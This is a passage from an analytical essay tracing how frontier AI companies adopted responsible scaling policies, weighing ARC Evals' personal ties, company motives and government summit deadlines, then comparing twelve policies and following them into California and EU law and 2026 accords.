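| Anthropic | Partner of ARC Evals; Christiano was a trustee; Karnofsky was married to its president | 19 September 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 |
| OpenAI | Barnes and Christiano had worked there; ARC Evals tested GPT-4 | 18 December 2023 | Bletchley summit, 1–2 November 2023 |
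| Google DeepMind | Barnes had worked there; its staff had written papers with Christiano; METR gave advice | 17 May 2024 | Bletchley summit; the Seoul summit began four days later |
| Meta | None documented | February 2025 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
| Microsoft | Indirect, through OpenAI | February 2025 | Seoul commitments |
| Amazon | Indirect, as an investor in Anthropic | February 2025 | Seoul commitments |
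| xAI | None documented | February 2025, as a draft | Seoul commitments |

The second column is probably incomplete for the last four companies. Painter said in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that METR "directly advises and helps many companies" with these policies, but he did not name the companies. Meta and Amazon also give METR free access to their models, although that may have started after they published their policies.

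The dates depend on what counts as a scaling policy. In October 2023, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each described their safety practices at the British government's request. Microsoft's reply mentioned capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's release. If that counted as a scaling policy, Microsoft's would predate OpenAI's. METR counts only the later documents, which set out a company's rules in one place.

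### What governments asked for

The White House commitments of July 2023 covered practices such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. The testing included self-replication, but a company could meet every commitment without saying which test result would make it stop.

In September 2023, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked seven companies for their safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The request covered nine areas. According to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), six of them matched commitments that many leading companies had made in July. "Responsible capability scaling", the first area on the list, was not among those six. This was the government's name for the approach behind scaling policies.

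The companies' replies appeared on 27 October, five days before the summit at Bletchley Park. The government said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", so a company could answer by describing what it already did. Even so, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the UK Summit* that getting substantive policies from the biggest labs, "even Meta", was an excellent development. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called most of the government's requests "fine asks" but found none of the replies adequate, though he thought some were clearly better than others.

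On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including all seven in the table, agreed to a firmer text at a summit in Seoul. In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, but they set the first deadline for companies to publish a framework.

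### Shared people as the whole explanation

One possible explanation is that personal ties were enough to spread scaling policies. If so, companies with former colleagues or current partners at ARC Evals should have adopted policies first, and those policies should resemble ARC Evals' proposal. Companies without such ties should have adopted them late or never.

The order fits the shared-people explanation well, since the three companies with direct ties were the first three of the seven. In a random order, the chance of that would be 1 in 35. But the order was unlikely to be random, because these three companies also had some of the most capable models and the largest groups of safety researchers. That gave them more reason than Amazon to think about dangerous abilities, regardless of whom their employees knew.

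Anthropic was the first of the three labs to adopt a scaling policy, even though Barnes and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI and neither had worked at Anthropic. Anthropic's ties were more recent, so if people did spread the policy, current contact probably mattered more than past employment.

Christiano had been writing papers with DeepMind's researchers since 2017, and six years passed without a scaling policy. That gap is weaker evidence against the influence of shared people than it seems. Painter dates METR's first version of the scaling policy idea to early 2023, with advice from Christiano and others, so before then there was no proposal for them to spread.

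Personal ties explain why DeepMind knew what to write, but not why it took until the week before the Seoul summit to publish a policy. Its researchers had published much of the idea in May 2023, knew the people at ARC Evals, and could read the proposal that September.

Personnel ties explain the late adopters least well. If ties were necessary, Meta and xAI should have had no policy, or should have formed ties first. METR's advice may have created some of those ties, but a company that asks an outside nonprofit for help has usually already decided that it needs a policy. According to Painter, companies with large security teams didn't by then need METR to explain information security and mostly wanted to know what their competitors had promised. That is closer to imitation than to influence through personal ties.

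### Companies that might have acted anyway

Another possibility is that companies would have written these policies even without ARC Evals or governments, because their leaders feared a catastrophe or thought a policy would be good for business.

The best evidence for this is Microsoft's reply to the British request. Microsoft (2023) said that it and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments mandating the same". When a model reached certain capability thresholds, the board had to review it before its first release. It had already reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. So two of the seven companies had a rule linking a model's abilities to extra scrutiny a year before ARC Evals existed.

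OpenAI (2023) described the same board in its own reply to the British government, and acknowledged that the board had only some of the features people associated with responsible scaling policies. The board decided whether to release a model but not whether to train one, which is the decision ARC Evals most wanted to influence. Even with the board in place, Microsoft did not publish a full policy until 2025. Microsoft would probably have had some internal review regardless of what outsiders did, but outsiders cannot check a private review.

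Both companies were also telling a government that was considering regulation how they had planned ahead, so they had reason to make the board sound as much like a scaling policy as they honestly could.

OpenAI's reply shows that its Preparedness Framework was under way by October 2023. OpenAI said it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. ARC Evals had defined scaling broadly enough to include better tools and training methods, so this was mostly an objection to the name. Microsoft's reply, published at the same time, called OpenAI's unfinished document a "Responsible Development Policy", so evidently even close partners had not settled on a name. OpenAI was developing its own policy, but with ARC Evals' proposal in mind.

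Leaders' beliefs may explain a good deal about Anthropic, whose founders cared about safety before any government asked them to. They explain less about xAI, where a leader's fear of AI was evidently not enough to produce an early policy. Elon Musk had warned about dangerous AI for years before he founded the company, yet it published only a draft in February 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates xAI's later framework to 20 August of that year.

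Commercial interest is hard to test as an explanation because it can predict almost anything. A published policy might reassure customers and make strict regulation seem unnecessary. Microsoft went further and supported licensing for frontier models, which could protect large companies from smaller rivals. But a serious policy is expensive. Painter described companies asking whether the recommended security was commercially viable. One person told him that a 30-person start-up might have to stop its research and put everyone on security. Business interests therefore seem to explain how strict the policies are better than they explain why the policies exist.

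The policies' publication dates are tightly bunched around the Seoul deadline, whereas they should be scattered if each company had acted on its own beliefs and interests. METR's comparison covered three policies in its first edition, in August 2024, and twelve in March 2025, so up to nine companies published in about seven months. The December 2025 edition still covered twelve.

### A borrowed design and a government deadline

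That bunching would be expected if people around ARC Evals provided the design and governments gave companies a reason to adopt it. If so, policies should share a structure, appear around government events, and reach companies with no ties to ARC Evals. Companies mainly responding to pressure should also be more willing to publish a document than to accept limits that might cost them money.

The late adopters fit this account closely. xAI was not among the seven companies Britain approached in 2023, and it published no policy then. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and had a draft policy by February 2025. Painter, speaking just before the French summit, said that several companies had published in the previous two days and that he expected more the next morning. This timing suggests that they were responding to the summit rather than acting from long-held conviction.

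Outside pressure explains the early adopters less well. OpenAI's framework appeared 46 days after the Bletchley summit ended, and the company linked it to its White House commitments. But there were so many government events in 2023 that a policy published in almost any month would have closely followed one. DeepMind's timing is stronger evidence, because the company published on the last Friday before the Seoul summit. Still, its staff had been working on these ideas for a year, so the summit more likely affected when DeepMind published than whether it did.

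In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI presents its Preparedness Framework as progress on the commitments it made at Bletchley and Seoul. But the framework was already five months old when OpenAI signed the Seoul text, so signing it cannot have prompted the framework. Companies have an incentive to present existing work as a promise kept, which makes such statements poor evidence of what caused the work.

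Anthropic is the main exception. Its policy came out 43 days before the Bletchley summit, and nobody had yet asked companies to sign anything like the Seoul text. Donelan's request also dates from September, and Anthropic replied by letter on 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). The request may have reached Anthropic before or after it published the policy, but even if the request came first, a few weeks is little time to write such a detailed policy. Anthropic may have expected regulation, but its leaders' beliefs and its close contact with ARC Evals are better explanations.

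The deadline also failed with many companies. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories are missing from METR's December 2025 list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The documents that companies did publish varied in quality. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported just after the deadline that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Governments could get most of the companies to publish a document without the power to punish them, but the document did not always contain what the company had promised.

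Of the three accounts, the combined one best explains the whole group, as long as it allows that personal ties and belief were probably enough to produce the first policy, Anthropic's. They also gave OpenAI and DeepMind a head start, and government pressure mattered more with each later adopter.

### The advisers behind the government requests

This conclusion treats governments as separate from the people around ARC Evals, and in September 2023 they were not. Four events that month happened within 20 days:

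- On 7 September, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce announced that ARC Evals was one of its partners.
- On 13 September, *TIME* reported on a California bill that would require AI labs to "practice responsible scaling".
- On 19 September, Anthropic published its policy.
- On 26 September, ARC Evals published its general proposal, and cited Donelan and the California senator as others who were already discussing responsible scaling.

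The politicians in that citation, from two continents, did not all reach the same idea independently. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the California bill in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, which says that ARC "was consulted in the development of the bill". It also quotes Christiano, who argued that most of the risk could be avoided if labs had clear policies for spotting early warning signs and reacting to them, and that California could hold labs accountable by requiring such policies.

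Wiener's proposal closely resembled a scaling policy. Companies would have to disclose which risks they tested for, how they would improve the tests, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities. It was an intent bill, which legislators use to invite comments before writing the full text, so it could not yet become law. But it showed companies what a legislator wanted a week before any of them had a policy. ARC Evals' own parent organisation had helped to shape the bill, which ARC Evals cited as outside interest.

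The British connection is less direct. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it would work closely with ARC Evals to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the Bletchley summit. Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. It was part of Donelan's department, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to her and the prime minister. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had one researcher with frontier AI experience. Eleven weeks later it had a team that included people from DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. METR also recruited from the last two.

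None of this shows who wrote Donelan's speech or put responsible capability scaling first on her list. The government's October paper is a better clue because it closely resembles the proposal ARC Evals had published a month earlier. It divides responsible capability scaling into seven practices, five of which correspond to the five components of ARC Evals' proposal. The other two are adapting protections to each stage of a model's release and sharing details with governments and other companies.

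The paper also uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", and recommends that outside evaluators be able to fine-tune a model, have enough time and see versions without safeguards. ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested the model. The government said it worked with research institutes, universities, companies and civil society on the paper, so DeepMind or Anthropic may also have suggested some of this. Still, ARC Evals is the most likely source of at least the terminology.

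The government had many advisers besides ARC. The Taskforce's board included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who had their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and weapons. The Taskforce's other partners included a cybersecurity firm and a group working on social effects of AI. Christiano was one of eight reviewers listed in *Frontier AI*, the UK government's pre-summit paper on AI risks. Another was Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

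Without ARC, Britain would probably still have held a summit and asked companies about safety, since it could have taken six of the nine areas it asked about from the White House commitments. But it might not have asked about scaling. So the government made the requests on its own authority, and people connected to ARC helped decide what to ask for.

The pattern continued after Seoul. In September 2024, the British testing institute AISI called for papers for an invitation-only conference, where companies and researchers would work to speed up the design of safety frameworks. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had both worked at OpenAI. A company with no former colleagues at METR could therefore meet members of the same network through the British government while writing its policy.

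### The wording of twelve policies

If the Seoul text was the main source for later policies, those policies should be most alike on the points it covers. They should also share features missing from the Seoul text if companies were learning from METR or from earlier policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) compares the policies on nine points, which can be checked against the Seoul commitments.

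| Element | In the Seoul text? | Policies that have it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | Yes | 12 |
| Accountability | Yes | 12 |
| Updating the policy | Partly: companies must explain changes | 12 |
| Security for model weights | Yes | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | Partly: thresholds may use capabilities or other measures | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | 9 |
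| Timing and frequency of tests | Partly: stages, but no intervals | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | 8 |
| Testing a model's full abilities | No | 7 |

The only element missing from the Seoul text is also the one the fewest policies include, which suggests that the text influenced the policies. But the text doesn't explain very well why some of the other elements are more common than others. Companies promised in Seoul to halt development if they could not control a model's risks, yet a third of the policies contain no such condition. Every policy includes something on accountability, which a company can satisfy with an internal committee. The more an element might burden a company, the fewer companies included it, as we would expect if outside pressure spread the policies.

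The rarest element is testing a model's full abilities. The evaluator gives the model good tools, prompting and sometimes extra training, so that a weak result reflects the model's limits and not a poor test. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 all address this. They could have learned about it from METR's published work, METR's advice, or the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but not from the Seoul commitments.

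The dangers that companies chose to cover also suggest an influence other than Seoul. The Seoul text mentions severe risks without naming any particular weapon or ability, but nearly all twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Both categories could have come from the White House commitments of July 2023, since Microsoft's reply that year listed biosecurity and cybersecurity among the tests it was preparing in line with them.

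Automated AI research is a better sign of professional influence. It appears in half of the policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding start-up Magic. Painter said companies seldom asked METR why they should test for it, because most already understood that if a model can improve itself, nobody can be confident about what it still won't be able to do next week. He had come to think this danger mattered more than autonomous replication.

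Others apparently agreed. In METR's list of the main dangers each company covers, only Magic still names autonomous replication and adaptation. Some companies have related categories: xAI and Naver list loss of control, and Microsoft lists advanced autonomy. If companies had simply copied ARC Evals' text, more of them would still list the danger it emphasised most.

METR's comparison is limited as evidence because it records only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence counts as much as a firm rule. It uses the versions in force in December 2025, so some wording may reflect newer laws rather than Seoul or the original authors. METR also says in the same document that it introduced the concept, which gives it an interest in finding the policies similar. This makes the differences it reports especially credible. For example, Cohere's framework deals mainly with harms such as malware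 and discrimination, and has no capability thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a stricter assessment, scored twelve companies' frameworks and concluded that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The companies had converged much more on publishing this type of document than on a shared safety standard.

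The Seoul text can account for the policies' common outline and much of their timing. The technical details and the choice of dangers came from people who worked on evaluations, or from documents they had written. Most of the twelve policies probably do not share an author, because no evidence puts the same person on more than a few of the drafts.

### From voluntary practice to law

Events roughly matched what ARC Evals had hoped for in its September 2023 post. It thought it realistic that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators could eventually build on them. OpenAI published its framework less than three months later. The comparisons and the first legal requirements followed in 2024 and 2025.

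California's law, Senate Bill 53, also came from Wiener. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Wiener's office says in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the law also requires companies to report the most critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. His 2023 proposal went further in some respects, with a body to review companies' plans and strong liability for companies that failed to take precautions.

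The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a more technical version. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. METR's contract with the European AI Office connects the network to this regulator too, but does not show that METR wrote the code.

These rules gave companies that wanted to operate in California or Europe a practical reason to revise their scaling policies. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind all issued new versions between July and September 2025, when the European code appeared and California's legislature passed its bill, though they may have had other reasons for doing so.

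Karnofsky thinks a requirement to have something like a scaling policy is a substantial part of the most promising AI regulation so far. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he adds that no law has come close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a measure is feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, governments pushed reluctant companies to adopt the early companies' practice, but that practice also limited what governments were willing to demand.

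By September 2026, Wiener and the sponsors of similar laws in New York and Illinois had called on the leading companies to agree, with independent verification, to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up (*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). State law already required companies to have a plan, but the legislators were now asking competitors to slow down together, which no company's own policy could achieve.

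Later that month, on 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, which the law firm Arnold & Porter discusses in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The commitments are voluntary, like those of July 2023, but they now have deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

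The six companies have less than four weeks to find auditors. Still only a few people can do the work, and many of them have worked for, tested or taken advice from the companies that will be hiring.
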